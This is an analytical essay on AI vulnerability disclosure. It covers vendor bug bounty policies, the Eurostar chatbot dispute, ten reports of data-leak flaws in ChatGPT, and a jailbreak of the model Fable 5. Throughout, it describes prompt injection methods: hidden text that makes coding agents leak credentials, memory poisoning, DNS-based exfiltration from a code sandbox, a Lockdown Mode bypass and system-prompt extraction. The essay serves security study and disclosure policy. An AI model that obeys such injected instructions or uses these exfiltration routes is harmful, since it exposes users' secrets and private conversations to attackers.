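The study also quotes the largest companies' rules as of August 2025. Google accepted reports of model extraction, explaining that a model's architecture and weights can be sensitive intellectual property. It rejected reports of jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and preventing them completely may be infeasible. It had a separate Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program for reports about misuse of its products.

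Microsoft published a table for rating the severity of AI vulnerabilities and described the types it accepted. For adversarial examples, it wanted inputs that reliably produced a highly unexpected output. It changed its AI rules more often than any other vendor in the study, mostly to adjust rewards. Microsoft's rules did not cover its subsidiary GitHub, which had its own policy and sent AI reports to a separate channel.

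Anthropic invited reports of "model safety concerns" in Claude, including problems that many companies did not treat as security issues. It had also extended its bug bounty to cover attacks on its safeguards.

OpenAI was the least receptive of the four to reports about its models' output. It described such problems as "strictly out of scope" for its bug bounty because they often require a lot of research and have no direct fix. Researchers could report them elsewhere, without a reward. OpenAI partly changed its position in 2026, when it introduced a Safety Bug Bounty that accepts reliable prompt injections.

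### Is some abuse inherent in a feature?

The study takes its title from Google's explanation that "abuse risks are often inherent to product features". A model that can write a persuasive letter for a charity can also write one for a fraudster, and the two letters may be almost identical. The vendor can't remove the model's ability to write the fraudster's letter without also making it worse at writing the charity's. Piao and colleagues compare this to a spell-checker, which nobody expects to leave the mistakes in an abusive message uncorrected.

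The argument is reasonable when a behaviour affects only the person who causes it and no single change would stop it. Bug bounties also work badly for such problems, because they pay for each separate fault and anyone can reword a successful jailbreak in countless ways. A vendor that paid for every version would spend a lot and learn little after the first few.

The argument is much weaker when someone else is harmed. Postbird's model may be inherently prone to following hidden instructions, but the company chose to let it write to unfamiliar addresses, and its engineers later removed that permission. Piao and colleagues describe a similar view, that a leak of private data is a vulnerability whether the attacker used SQL injection or prompt injection.

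Vendors also sometimes decline a report because the flaw is hard to fix. But even when a vendor can't fix a flaw, it is useful to know where the flaw occurs. OpenAI's new bounty suggests that a company can pay for examples of a problem it doesn't expect to solve, presumably because they help it reduce the damage.

One of the nine most supportive vendors accepted certain reports only when a model's output changed the state of a victim's account or data. Such a rule works well here because it excludes the insulting poem and includes Ines's finding, and nobody has to decide whether prompt injection in general is a vulnerability.

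### How the policies compare with incidents and research

Vendors prioritize different problems from those that reach the news. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents in the study, and misinformation 15%, but only 5% of the 264 vendors accepted reports about such content. Academic security researchers' priorities were closer to the vendors'. More than half of the researchers' papers were about attacks on models, such as adversarial examples, data poisoning and extraction.

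This does not show that vendors are neglecting the most serious problems, because the incident database relies heavily on media coverage, and a chatbot's offensive answer is easy to report on. A vendor may fix a data leak before any journalist hears of it, or an attacker may exploit one without anybody noticing. Many harmful answers are also examples of a problem the vendor already knows about, so Piao and colleagues don't argue that bug bounties should cover all of them. They recommend that vendors at least track such reports and share data that outsiders can study.

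Policies have also tended to follow the other two. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but Google and Microsoft were the first vendors in the sample to put such attacks explicitly in scope, in 2023. The delay was shorter for prompt injection and jailbreaks. The earliest AI-related change the team found was in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bug bounty. The next was in 2020, when Asana accepted prompt injection, although the study gives both March and June as the month. Both are more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, so the 2020 date deserves checking.

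Vendors may have accepted reports of AI vulnerabilities under general rules long before they mentioned AI. Their delay in mentioning it is therefore weak evidence that they were slow to accept such reports.

### Coding agents that leaked credentials

A vendor can also accept a report and pay for it but tell its customers very little. This happened to the security researcher Aonan Guan with three companies after he found that their coding agents could leak credentials, the secret keys programs use to log in to other services. His account appears in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft Claude Code Gemini Cli Github* (2026), a copy of a blog post dated 15 April 2026.

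All three agents work on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review checks proposed changes for security problems. Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent do more general programming tasks. Each agent reads text that strangers can write, such as the title of a proposed change or a bug report. Each ran in an environment that held the project's credentials. Guan showed that instructions hidden in the text could make an agent copy the credentials to where the stranger could read them. He investigated the Google and GitHub agents with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University.

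By default, GitHub withholds credentials when a proposed change comes from an outsider's copy of the project, but some projects override this setting, which makes them less safe. A project member had to assign the task to Copilot, but the instructions were invisible on the page the member would normally read.

The dates below come from BestHub's *Prompt Injection Threat*, and the responses from Guan's account.

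| Product | Reported | Bounty | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | 17 October 2025 | $100, November 2025 | Rated the flaw critical, blocked one command and updated the documentation |
| Gemini CLI Action | 29 October 2025 | $1,337, January 2026 | Accepted the report and credited five researchers |
| Copilot Agent | 8 February 2026 | $500, March 2026 | Closed the report, then reopened it and called the problem a known limitation |

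Anthropic's response is the hardest to understand from outside. The company raised its severity score for the flaw from 9.3 to 9.4 on a standard scale of 0 to 10, and also said that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". These statements are compatible, because a tool may be unsuitable for reading strangers' text and the consequences of using it that way may be severe. But a customer who installed a security reviewer might well have expected it to cope with hostile contributions. According to Guan, an attacker could also get the same information without the command that Anthropic blocked, so the change mitigated the flaw without removing its cause.

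GitHub first told Guan that the issue was already known, posed no significant security risk and did not reproduce in its tests. He replied that he had found a filter in Copilot's code that removes credentials from part of the agent's environment. This was a strong reply to the claim that the leak did not matter, because GitHub had evidently built the filter to prevent this kind of leak and Guan had got around it. GitHub reopened the report, then described the problem as a "previously identified architectural limitation" and said it was exploring ways to restrict the exposure further. BestHub lists a fix for Copilot in March 2026, but GitHub's statement reads more like a plan for one.

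Guan largely agrees with the vendors that the weakness is inherent. He argues that prompt injection is not an ordinary bug here, because an agent has to read contributors' text to do its job. But he disagrees with the vendors about what should follow and, like David C, wants an agent to have only the tools and credentials its task requires. An agent that summarises bug reports, for example, doesn't need a key that lets it change the code.

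### What customers lose without an identifier

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, none of the three companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE, so people using older versions did not know about the risk. Anthropic made public changes to the tool's code and added security advice to the documentation, but a customer would have had to reread one or the other to notice. Guan's post on 15 April came 141 days after Anthropic's fix on 25 November.

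With a CVE, a company could have learned of the problem automatically, because many businesses use programs that check their software against lists of known vulnerabilities and warn them of a match. The entry would also have listed the affected versions, so the company could tell whether it still needed to update.

Updating the tool would not have been enough in this case, because a key that an attacker had already copied would keep working until the customer replaced it. As with ShadowLeak, customers needed to know the dates of exposure, and here they also needed a list of the credentials the agent could read. According to SecurityWeek, the stolen credentials could appear in a log entry in GitHub's automation service. A company that updated the tool for some other reason in December would have had no cause to search logs from October.

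Vendors have a reasonable argument against issuing a CVE for every successful prompt injection. If any agent that reads strangers' text is susceptible, the CVE list could fill up with entries that describe the same general weakness and offer no fix. The argument fits Copilot best, since GitHub described no complete fix for it, but it fits Claude Code Security Review poorly. Anthropic had rated a specific flaw in that product as critical and released a change to address it, so customers had good reason to prefer the later version. Even for Copilot, GitHub could have published an advisory explaining which settings were risky.

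The companies' detailed policies did not lead to better public notice in this case. The Edinburgh team counted Anthropic, Google and Microsoft among the nine vendors most supportive of AI reports, but Cursor, whose policy does not mention such reports, had published an advisory about a prompt injection. One example on each side cannot establish a general pattern, but it shows why the study's groups are a poor guide to what vendors will tell their customers.

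Competitors sometimes provide information about vulnerabilities that vendors don't. Microsoft has publicly described how another Anthropic product, the Claude Code GitHub Action, could expose a project's secrets when it processed untrusted content. This was useful to Anthropic's customers, but they should not have to depend on another company's researchers for such information.

### The Eurostar dispute

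The Edinburgh study left out companies like Eurostar, the operator of high-speed trains between Britain and the continent, which had put a chatbot on its website but doesn't develop AI products. Eurostar had a published disclosure policy, so the study would have counted it among the vendors with a channel. Ross Donald of the security firm Pen Test Partners tried to use that channel in June 2025.

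Donald had found four weaknesses. Willing (2025) explains in *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* that the server checked only the newest message in a conversation against its content rules, so a user could change earlier messages undetected. Donald used this to make the chatbot reveal its system prompt and the name of the underlying model. He could also make it display web code of his choice in his own chat window. Finally, the server accepted made-up identification numbers for conversations and messages, so one user might have been able to interfere with another's chat.

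Press reports give this sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 June 2025 | Pen Test Partners emails its report to Eurostar's disclosure address and gets no acknowledgement |
| 18 June | It sends a follow-up, which also goes unanswered |
| 7 July | It contacts Eurostar's head of security through LinkedIn, who directs it to the disclosure programme it has already used |
| Later in the exchange | Eurostar says it has no record of the report, and a security executive mentions blackmail |
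| 22 December | Pen Test Partners publishes its findings, 194 days after the first email |

The first two dates come from City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*, and the others from Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws*. The record was missing because Eurostar had outsourced its disclosure programme after receiving the email and had opened a new page with a form. Donald wondered how many other reports had been lost in the move.

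The accusation of blackmail is harder to assess. According to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025), the executive suggested that further attempts to draw attention to the issue could look like blackmail. Donald replied that blackmail requires a threat and that his firm had made none. Several outlets repeated the story, but they relied on Pen Test Partners, so their reports are not independent confirmation. Eurostar neither confirms nor denies the remark in the statements City AM quotes.

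Eurostar could have checked its official address before raising the subject of blackmail. Pen Test Partners had written to that address twice before it tried LinkedIn, and none of the press accounts mentions a demand for money. Companies do receive messages from people who threaten to publish a flaw unless they are paid, so a busy executive might suspect extortion after getting an unexpected LinkedIn message about security flaws. In February 2025, months before Donald's report, Eurostar already reserved the right in its policy to deal with "attack and extortion attempts", and a copy of the policy from March 2026 has the same sentence.

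Eurostar's defence was more about the risk to customers than its handling of the report. The company told City AM that the chatbot was experimental, had no access to other systems and put no sensitive customer data at risk, since customers' data was behind a login. It also said that it encouraged responsible disclosure and had promptly addressed any issues found during early testing. Eurostar may have made the repairs promptly, though their dates are not public. But its statement does not fit the way it handled the correspondence, and SiliconANGLE reports that it later acknowledged overlooking the original email.

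### Were the Eurostar findings vulnerabilities?

The blogger mldangelo, who works on Promptfoo, a tool for testing language models against attacks, argued that most of Donald's findings were not vulnerabilities. He said a vulnerability must cross a security boundary and have a demonstrated impact, such as access to someone else's account. Getting around the chatbot's content check only let Donald send the model different text, and the model had no special privileges to misuse. The system prompt was not very secret either, since Anthropic and xAI publish some of theirs.

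He took the display of web code more seriously and said Eurostar should fix it. But Donald had shown it only in his own browser, and HackerOne's standard rules exclude such findings unless they affect other accounts. The unchecked identification numbers might have allowed access to other people's conversations, but Donald had not shown that they did. Pen Test Partners itself wrote that the issues "weren't desperately serious".

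This is persuasive as a judgement of severity. Hackread called the flaws critical, but the evidence doesn't support that. Many vendors in the Edinburgh study would probably have rejected parts of the report too, since they often require a demonstrated impact. Some had specifically excluded the extraction of a model's prompt.

The criticism is less convincing about the identification numbers. To prove that one customer could reach another's chat, Donald would have had to try it, and mldangelo acknowledges that such a test was out of scope. Pen Test Partners said it did not try to access other users' conversations or data. The lack of proof therefore reflects the firm's restraint as well as the limits of its finding. Once somebody had read the report, Eurostar could have settled the question safely with two test accounts of its own.

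A low severity rating doesn't excuse Eurostar's silence either. When a security team replies that it considers a finding minor, as GitHub first did with Guan, the researcher can accept the decision or send better evidence, but Donald received no decision. The chatbot then handled only simple enquiries, and his main concern was what might happen if Eurostar later connected it to bookings or personal details. Replying early would have given the company a chance to fix the weaknesses before it added such features.

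The accounts of the repair also differ. Willing reports that Pen Test Partners confirmed the fixes before publishing, but quotes Donald as saying the firm still did not know how Eurostar had fixed the issues "or if they even fully fixed every issue". He may have repeated his original attacks and found that they no longer worked. If so, he would be as unsure about other versions of the attack as Ines was about Postbird.

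## When do researchers publish, and how much do they reveal?

Pen Test Partners published more than six months after its first email, and reportedly confirmed Eurostar's repairs beforehand. Other researchers have published while their attack still worked. Reports about ChatGPT are the easiest to compare, because OpenAI received all of them and several researchers included a timeline.

### Ten reports to OpenAI

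Rehberger, Tenable and Radware made six of the ten reports in the table below. The other four came from three other security companies. *ChatGPT Tainted Memories* (Paz, 2025) describes LayerX's discovery that a malicious web page could plant instructions in ChatGPT's Memory. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) covers a leak from the sealed environment where ChatGPT runs code. That environment could not contact websites directly, but it could look up their domain names, and the lookups could carry pieces of a conversation to an attacker.

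Permiso's *ChatGPhish* shows how text planted on a web page could make ChatGPT add a fake security alert to its summary of the page. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that Check Point found a way around OpenAI's optional protection against data exfiltration.

| Finding | Reported | Fixed | Published | State at publication | Detail released |
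|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehberger: image links | April 2023 | Partly, December 2023 | Demonstrated December 2023 | Open, then partly blocked the next day | Demonstration |
| Rehberger: gaps in url_safe | October 2024 | No date given | 2025, after April | Some gaps open | Attack explained, prompt withheld |
| Tenable: bing.com links | 10 December 2024 | No date given | 4 March 2025 or later | Unresolved | Gap explained |
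| Tenable: self-submitting link | 15 April 2025 | 30 April 2025 | After the fix | Fixed | Cause and solution explained |
| Radware: ShadowLeak | 18 June 2025 | 3 September 2025 (OpenAI's notice) | 18 September 2025 | Fixed | Detailed account |
| Radware: ZombieAgent | 26 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 | 8 January 2026 | Fixed | Detailed account |
| LayerX: Memory | By 27 October 2025 | No date given | 27 October 2025 | Not stated | Summary |
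| Check Point: code environment | No date given | 20 February 2026 | 30 March 2026 | Fixed | Mechanism explained |
| Permiso: fake alerts | 29 April 2026 | No date given | 29 May 2026 | No fix recorded | Working prompts |
| Check Point: Lockdown Mode | No date given | 18 September 2026 | 5 November 2026 | Fixed | Mechanism explained |

Two of the publication dates are earliest possible dates. The last entry in Tenable's timeline for the bing.com gap is 4 March 2025, so the advisory was published on or after that day. Rehberger wrote his 2025 post more than two years after his report of April 2023. The next table gives the intervals based on these dates.

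| Finding | Report to fix | Fix to publication | Report to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehberger: image links | About 8 months, for a partial fix | None | About 8 months |
| Rehberger: gaps in url_safe | Open at publication | None | At least 5 months |
| Tenable: bing.com links | Open at publication | None | At least 84 days |
| Tenable: self-submitting link | 15 days | Unknown | Unknown |
| Radware: ShadowLeak | 77 days | 15 days | 92 days |
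| Radware: ZombieAgent | 81 days | 23 days | 104 days |
| Check Point: code environment | Unknown | 38 days | Unknown |
| Permiso: fake alerts | No fix recorded | None | 30 days |
| Check Point: Lockdown Mode | Unknown | 48 days | Unknown |

The 77 days for ShadowLeak run from the report to the day OpenAI told Radware about the fix. Radware dates the fix itself to early August, about seven weeks after the report.

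The three exact intervals from report to fix average about 58 days, but this probably understates how long OpenAI takes. The average leaves out every report that was still open when the finder published, and those are likely to be the slow ones. The bing.com gap had already been open for longer than any of the three intervals. The 15-day fix was also a change to ordinary web code, so it is weak evidence of how long it takes to change a model or redesign a feature.

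The sample is just ten reports, all about OpenAI. It includes only flaws that researchers chose to publish, so it leaves out any that OpenAI fixed quietly or whose finders gave up or agreed to say nothing. Most of the researchers work for companies that sell security products and benefit from alarming discoveries. The dates can't show whether waiting made anyone safer, since that depends on how many attackers used each flaw before and after publication, and nobody outside OpenAI can count them.

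One report shows how a case can stay out of such a table. In *URGENT*, Uzonyi (2026) recounts how ChatGPT gave him what appeared to be another person's medical information during ordinary use. Reviewers closed his first report as not reproducible, but later reopened it, rated the problem critical and paid him $2,000. OpenAI never confirmed that the information belonged to a real person. When he asked for a publication date, OpenAI replied that its analysis was still in progress. Until it finished, he could say only that he had submitted a report and received an award. Bugcrowd has since published his account, which still carries a notice that OpenAI had not approved it.

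### Three reports that researchers published without a known fix

Rehberger was surprised in 2025 to find that some of the gaps he had reported the previous October could still be exploited. He asked OpenAI about them several times in the month before he published but received no update, according to Embrace The Red. The possible damage had also grown since his first report, because by 2025 ChatGPT could draw on summaries of a user's earlier chats. One malicious document could therefore expose unrelated conversations.

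OpenAI acknowledged Tenable's report on the day it arrived and added another person to the correspondence on 3 January 2025. Tenable asked for an update five more times over the next 60 days, but its timeline lists no reply.

Permiso received three different answers to its reports. OpenAI said on 30 April 2026 that it could not reproduce the problem from the details provided. Permiso sent a fuller report the next day, with screenshots and clearer steps. The reviewers first marked the new report "not applicable" and later called it a duplicate of an earlier report. Permiso asked for clarification on 7 May and published 22 days later.

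A finder whose report is marked as a duplicate can infer that the vendor already knows about the problem, but not when a fix will come or whether the earlier report covered the same consequences. Permiso had listed several consequences, including phishing links, QR codes that take the victim to a site on their phone, and images that reveal the reader's IP address when they load.

OpenAI may also have considered some of this behaviour acceptable under its January rule, which allows addresses that its crawler has already found. Permiso's image addresses contained no private data and were on a public GitHub page, where the crawler could have found them. This might explain "not applicable", although OpenAI's reasons are not public. Even if that was the reason, a fake account warning in ChatGPT's own typeface is a risk that users would want to know about.

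### Lockdown Mode and its stated promise

Researchers had a description to test Lockdown Mode against, whereas they had to guess what url_safe was supposed to do. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) presented Lockdown Mode in February as a setting for business customers at unusual risk, such as executives and security teams. OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June.

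The setting limits or turns off features that connect ChatGPT to the outside world, including live browsing, Deep Research, Agent Mode and file downloads. In this mode, ChatGPT browses stored copies of web pages, so that "no live network requests leave OpenAI's controlled network". OpenAI calls the restrictions deterministic, meaning they apply every time and do not depend on the model's judgement. The Next Web notes in *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* that the restrictions cannot prevent prompt injection. A malicious document can still mislead the model, but the model should have no way to send out the data it can access.

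Willison (2026) inferred that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a sufficiently determined attempt to steal data. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, said that the mode was not meant for everyone and that people at higher risk would find it worth the loss of features.

Check Point got around it through a feature that previews web pages inside ChatGPT. The preview runs in a sandbox, a closed-off area that keeps the page's code away from the user's account and stops it from contacting other servers without permission. ChatGPT blocked direct attempts to open a new window, but Check Point found an indirect way to open one outside the sandbox. In the desktop app, an attacker could use this to take chat data without the user clicking anything.

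OpenAI's description of Lockdown Mode made this result easy to interpret. If private data reaches an outside server while the mode is on, the mode has failed at its stated purpose, and one clear example is enough to show it. Rehberger's nine approved addresses in 2023 were much harder to interpret because he didn't know which of the 36 OpenAI had meant to approve. A written promise doesn't make it any easier to prove that a protection works, though, since Check Point could have tried a thousand other routes without finding a leak and still missed the pop-up window.

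OpenAI's sentence about network requests may have remained true, because it described browsing and Check Point's route did not use the browsing tool. But OpenAI also listed networking in Canvas, its workspace for documents and code, among the features the mode restricts. Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, thinks the previews are the latest version of Canvas. If he is right, the bypass broke a restriction that OpenAI had listed.

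### Does publicity make a vendor act sooner?

Researchers who publish before a fix often hope to pressure the vendor. The most suggestive example is from December 2023, when OpenAI released url_safe, its first partial block on the image leak, the day after Rehberger's demonstration. OpenAI had known about the leak for about eight months, and it probably didn't design and release the block overnight. It may have brought the release forward because of the publicity, or the timing may have been a coincidence.

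Rehberger's 2025 post is weaker evidence that publicity prompts fixes. Changes to url_safe followed around August of that year, but before he published, Rehberger had already seen signs that work was under way. OpenAI also fixed the self-submitting link that Tenable reported and both leaks that Radware reported before the public knew about them. Publicity may still help when a vendor has neglected a report. A few cases can't test this properly, because nobody can observe how long the same flaw would have stayed open without publicity.

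A deadline can put pressure on a vendor without early publication, if the vendor knows about it. Tenable's timeline for the bing.com gap lists six requests for an update but no planned publication date. If Tenable did not give OpenAI a date privately, OpenAI had less reason to hurry.

### What a warning is worth to users

The argument from users' safety is stronger, because people often can't detect these attacks themselves. Check Point demonstrated this with a custom version of ChatGPT that posed as a personal doctor. A user uploaded laboratory results and described some symptoms. The program sent the patient's name and its medical assessment to a server run by the researchers, but when the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT confidently replied that it had not. The reply was an error rather than a lie, since the model operated on the assumption that the code environment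 could not send data out. A user who relied on that answer would not have learned of the leak until Check Point published its findings.

How much a warning helps depends on what people can do about it. After Permiso's post, a reader could stop asking ChatGPT to summarise unfamiliar pages, or treat any account alert in a summary as part of the page. eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) stresses that the attack does not compromise ChatGPT, so either change of habit removes most of the danger. To protect themselves, Rehberger's readers would have had to keep untrusted documents and web pages out of ChatGPT, giving up much of what they used it for.

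There is also a good chance that someone else already knows about a flaw. Tenable reported its gap in url_safe at most ten weeks after Rehberger reported similar ones. Another person had apparently reported Permiso's problem first, and OpenAI told Check Point that it had found the cause of the code environment leak internally. If independent discovery is this common, staying silent does not keep a flaw between the finder and the vendor. However, these examples are biased towards overlap, because people don't notice when a flaw has only one finder.

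The image leak is an extreme case. Willison's *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* described Roman Samoilenko's version of it in April 2023, the same month Rehberger reported the leak to OpenAI. Attackers could read about the method throughout the eight months before the partial fix, so later demonstrations gave them fairly little new information.

### What publication gives attackers

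Permiso's post carried a much greater risk because it printed the hidden text from its tests when its own timeline listed no fix. Anyone who could edit a web page could have copied the text that day. OpenAI's reviewers needed exact instructions because they had failed to reproduce the first report, but Permiso could have sent those privately and limited the public post to a description and picture of the fake alert.

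Publishing after a fix is usually safer for a hosted service than for ordinary software. When a company releases a patch for a program on people's own computers, attackers can study the announcement and target everyone who hasn't installed the patch. Known flaws like these are called N-days. The Hacker News (2026) quotes a warning from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, that advanced AI models could help attackers exploit N-days and undiscovered flaws "at an unprecedented scale". OpenAI made the Lockdown Mode repair on its own servers, according to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*, so by the time Check Point published, its exact method should no longer have worked against any ChatGPT user.

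A variation on a published attack may still work after the vendor has fixed the original. Radware reported a way around the ShadowLeak fix eight days after publishing the original attack, and OpenAI took another 81 days to block it. Radware had a head start, having known about the fix since early September, but a capable outsider could have followed the same reasoning from the published account. Publishing after a vendor says it has fixed a flaw is therefore safer only to the extent that the fix also covers close variations of the attack.

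The same idea can work on another company's product. In March 2026, two months before its post about ChatGPT, Permiso published a similar attack on Microsoft's Copilot that put the instructions in an email instead of a web page. Anyone who read the Copilot post could have tried the idea on ChatGPT before Permiso reported the flaw to OpenAI. The Hacker News describes a related attack on BrowserOS, an open-source AI browser, in which a misleading summary persuaded people to approve a request for access. BrowserOS fixed this in a new version, which protects only people who install it. Permiso's timeline for the ChatGPT flaw lists no warning to any vendor except OpenAI.

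Reports about actual attacks do little to settle the argument. The Hacker News (2026) wrote that there was no evidence that anyone had maliciously exploited the first leak Check Point reported. Infosecurity Magazine's *ChatGPT Security Issue Enabled Data Theft via Single Prompt* says it is unknown whether anyone did. The second wording is better because outsiders could not look for evidence.

### Does a 90-day deadline suit a hosted service?

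Researchers who find flaws in ordinary software often give the vendor about 90 days before publishing. HiddenLayer gives 60 days with a possible extension of 30, which is the same total. Part of that time is for customers to receive, test and install a patch, which they don't have to do with a hosted service. A week after Tenable reported a self-submitting link to OpenAI, a fix was running for 1% of users, and eight days later it was running for everyone.

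That is a reason for a shorter deadline when the fault is in ordinary code. When the fault is in the model's behaviour or a feature's basic design, the vendor may need the full 90 days, and rushing could produce another narrow fix like the one for ShadowLeak. The ZombieAgent fix would have just met a 90-day limit, and under HiddenLayer's rules OpenAI would have needed the extension.

A deadline also needs a realistic definition of "fixed". Even OpenAI doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection, so a researcher who waits for a complete fix may never publish. A more sensible test is whether the reported route to the user's data, or any obvious variation of it, still works.

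Users of a hosted service can't patch it, but they can often stop using the risky part. A business could have protected itself from ShadowLeak on any day after 18 June 2025 by disconnecting Gmail from Deep Research. It needed to know only that the combination was unsafe for the moment, not how the attack worked. Attackers would learn where to look from an early notice, but a feature that reads email from strangers is already an obvious target. Publishing in two stages would therefore work better. Researchers could name the feature in a short notice within a week or two, then publish the technical account after the repair or at the deadline.

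The vendor is in the best position to give the first notice because it can reach every user of the feature. It can also switch the feature off for everyone, which protects people who never read security news and reveals less about the flaw than a notice would. But then all its customers lose the feature, including those who never give it anything sensitive, so a vendor will probably do this only for severe flaws.

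Researchers' delays after a fix are harder to justify on a hosted service. Radware waited 15 and 23 days, and Check Point waited 38 and 48. ChatGPT's users already had the repair, so they did not need time to install it. The delay could give the researcher time to test variations and warn other vendors, or just to finish writing. Meanwhile, customers who may have lost data did not know to look for signs of it. This matters most for Lockdown Mode, because the people who had turned it on had the most reason to worry. They learned seven weeks after the repair that attackers could have bypassed it, and neither The Hacker News nor TechRadar reports how long the flaw had existed.

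### Describing a risk without the working prompt

Several researchers have looked for a compromise between staying silent and publishing complete instructions for an attack. Rehberger left the exact prompt out of his 2025 post and promised to publish it once OpenAI had fixed the problem. But he explained the sequence of the attack and named a trusted domain where an attacker could rent storage and read the logs. A specialist could have written a new prompt from this description, so the omission mainly stopped people who only copy existing prompts.

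The domain was arguably the more sensitive detail. It also made the post convincing, since Rehberger could hardly have argued for a tighter, published list of trusted domains without an example. He could have described the domain as "a large cloud provider's storage service", which would have supported the same argument and slowed an attacker somewhat.

LayerX held back more. Paz explained that a malicious link could exploit a user's existing login to plant instructions in ChatGPT's Memory, where they would affect later conversations, but he withheld the technical details needed to repeat the attack. Users got a fair idea of the danger, but outsiders could check few of LayerX's claims. In its headline, LayerX announced the first vulnerability in Atlas, OpenAI's browser, but it wrote in the text that the flaw affected ChatGPT users in any browser. It also claimed that Atlas users were up to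 90% more exposed to phishing than Chrome or Edge users, and it did not say whether OpenAI had fixed the flaw.

The security company Parameter Labs published nearly all the details of a ChatGPT vulnerability in October 2026, after OpenAI had fixed it. The flaw allowed an attacker to take over an account through a shared ChatGPT link. With those details, Willison could follow each stage of the attack and judge the $5,000 reward rather low for something so serious. The details were also useful a week later, when Check Point published its Lockdown Mode bypass in the same preview feature. Check Point told The Hacker News that the two vulnerabilities were different, but a reader with only a summary of each could easily have confused them and assumed that one fix had dealt with both.

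Some details should stay private even after a complete fix. Uzonyi left out any details that might identify the person whose medical information he believed he had seen, and asked for later versions of his account to omit them too. That person had not agreed to appear in a security report. He also withheld the exact sequence of messages, but only until OpenAI approved its release. He wants programmes to give people who report serious privacy problems a definite publication timetable once the vendor has confirmed a fix.

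### OpenAI's rules when it is the finder

OpenAI also finds flaws in other organisations' software, increasingly with AI tools, and must then decide when to publish them and how much to reveal. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers both commercial products and open-source projects. The company first reports flaws privately and usually publishes them only with the explicit consent of the vendor or maintainer. A security engineer reviews each report before it goes out, including those an automated system produced.

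OpenAI's policy does not set a fixed number of days before publication. "We do not commit to strict publication timelines," OpenAI writes. It may publish if it has consent or if there is credible evidence that attackers are already using the flaw. It may also publish if the vendor does not respond, seems unlikely to act or has not been diligent, if the law requires it, or if publication is essential to protect people or property. A separate clause allows publication when OpenAI and the vendor disagree materially about severity or repairs.

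These exceptions would have covered most of the early publications about ChatGPT. Rehberger and Tenable had repeatedly asked for updates and received none, which fits the exception for an unresponsive vendor. Permiso and OpenAI appear to have disagreed about how serious the fake alerts were. By its own standards, OpenAI would have little ground to object to the timing of these three posts, though it could fairly object to Permiso publishing working prompts.

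There are reasonable arguments for leaving out a deadline. An AI tool may find hundreds of flaws in a project that a few volunteers maintain, and a fixed deadline for each flaw could overwhelm them. Flexibility also lets OpenAI publish sooner when attacks have started. But vendors cannot plan their fixes if they don't know how long OpenAI will wait. OpenAI could have kept the flexibility and still stated how long it normally waits, as HiddenLayer does.

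The policy also leaves OpenAI freer to disclose flaws than some of the people who report flaws to it. The terms of OpenAI's bug bounty required Uzonyi to get the company's approval before discussing a flaw it had already repaired. OpenAI says it will generally not take part in other organisations' bug bounties, and it reserves the right to publish without consent or to inform government agencies and coordinators instead. It gives no reason for avoiding bounties, but doing so means it does not have to accept their conditions on publication.

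When OpenAI finds a flaw in a product it uses, its staff check whether the company is exposed and alert the affected teams. This is a sensible precaution that lets OpenAI protect itself before the vendor has a fix. A business that had connected its email to Deep Research in the summer of 2025 could not do the same, because it first heard of ShadowLeak three months after OpenAI did.

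## How serious is a jailbreak, and who should be told first?

The researchers who found flaws in ChatGPT could pressure OpenAI mainly by publishing. In June 2026, an unpublished report had a far greater effect on Anthropic. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released days earlier with hidden limits on AI research. The US government heard about the finding and imposed export controls, and Anthropic switched the model off for all customers.

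The finding was a jailbreak. Google's reason for rejecting jailbreak reports, that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, does not hold when the model's output could help the user break into other people's computers. But it is hard to judge how much a particular jailbreak would help, and Anthropic and the government had not agreed on how to do so.

### From Amazon's test to the shutdown

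Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also produced code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

According to Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with White House officials during a call scheduled to discuss something else. The officials encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. He also told Bessent that he was concerned about the cyber capabilities of every leading model.

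This version comes from two people familiar with Amazon, and it makes the report to the government sound almost accidental. The sources in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describe a more deliberate decision. They say Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share its report, and at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon has confirmed neither version.

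The table lists the main events in US Eastern time. The time of the letter comes from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| 11 June | Jassy tells White House officials and Bessent about the jailbreak |
| 12 June, early | Officials spend hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to one of them |
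| 12 June, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to an Anthropic source |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export control letter |
| 12 June, 9:59 p.m. | Fable 5 stops answering through the API |
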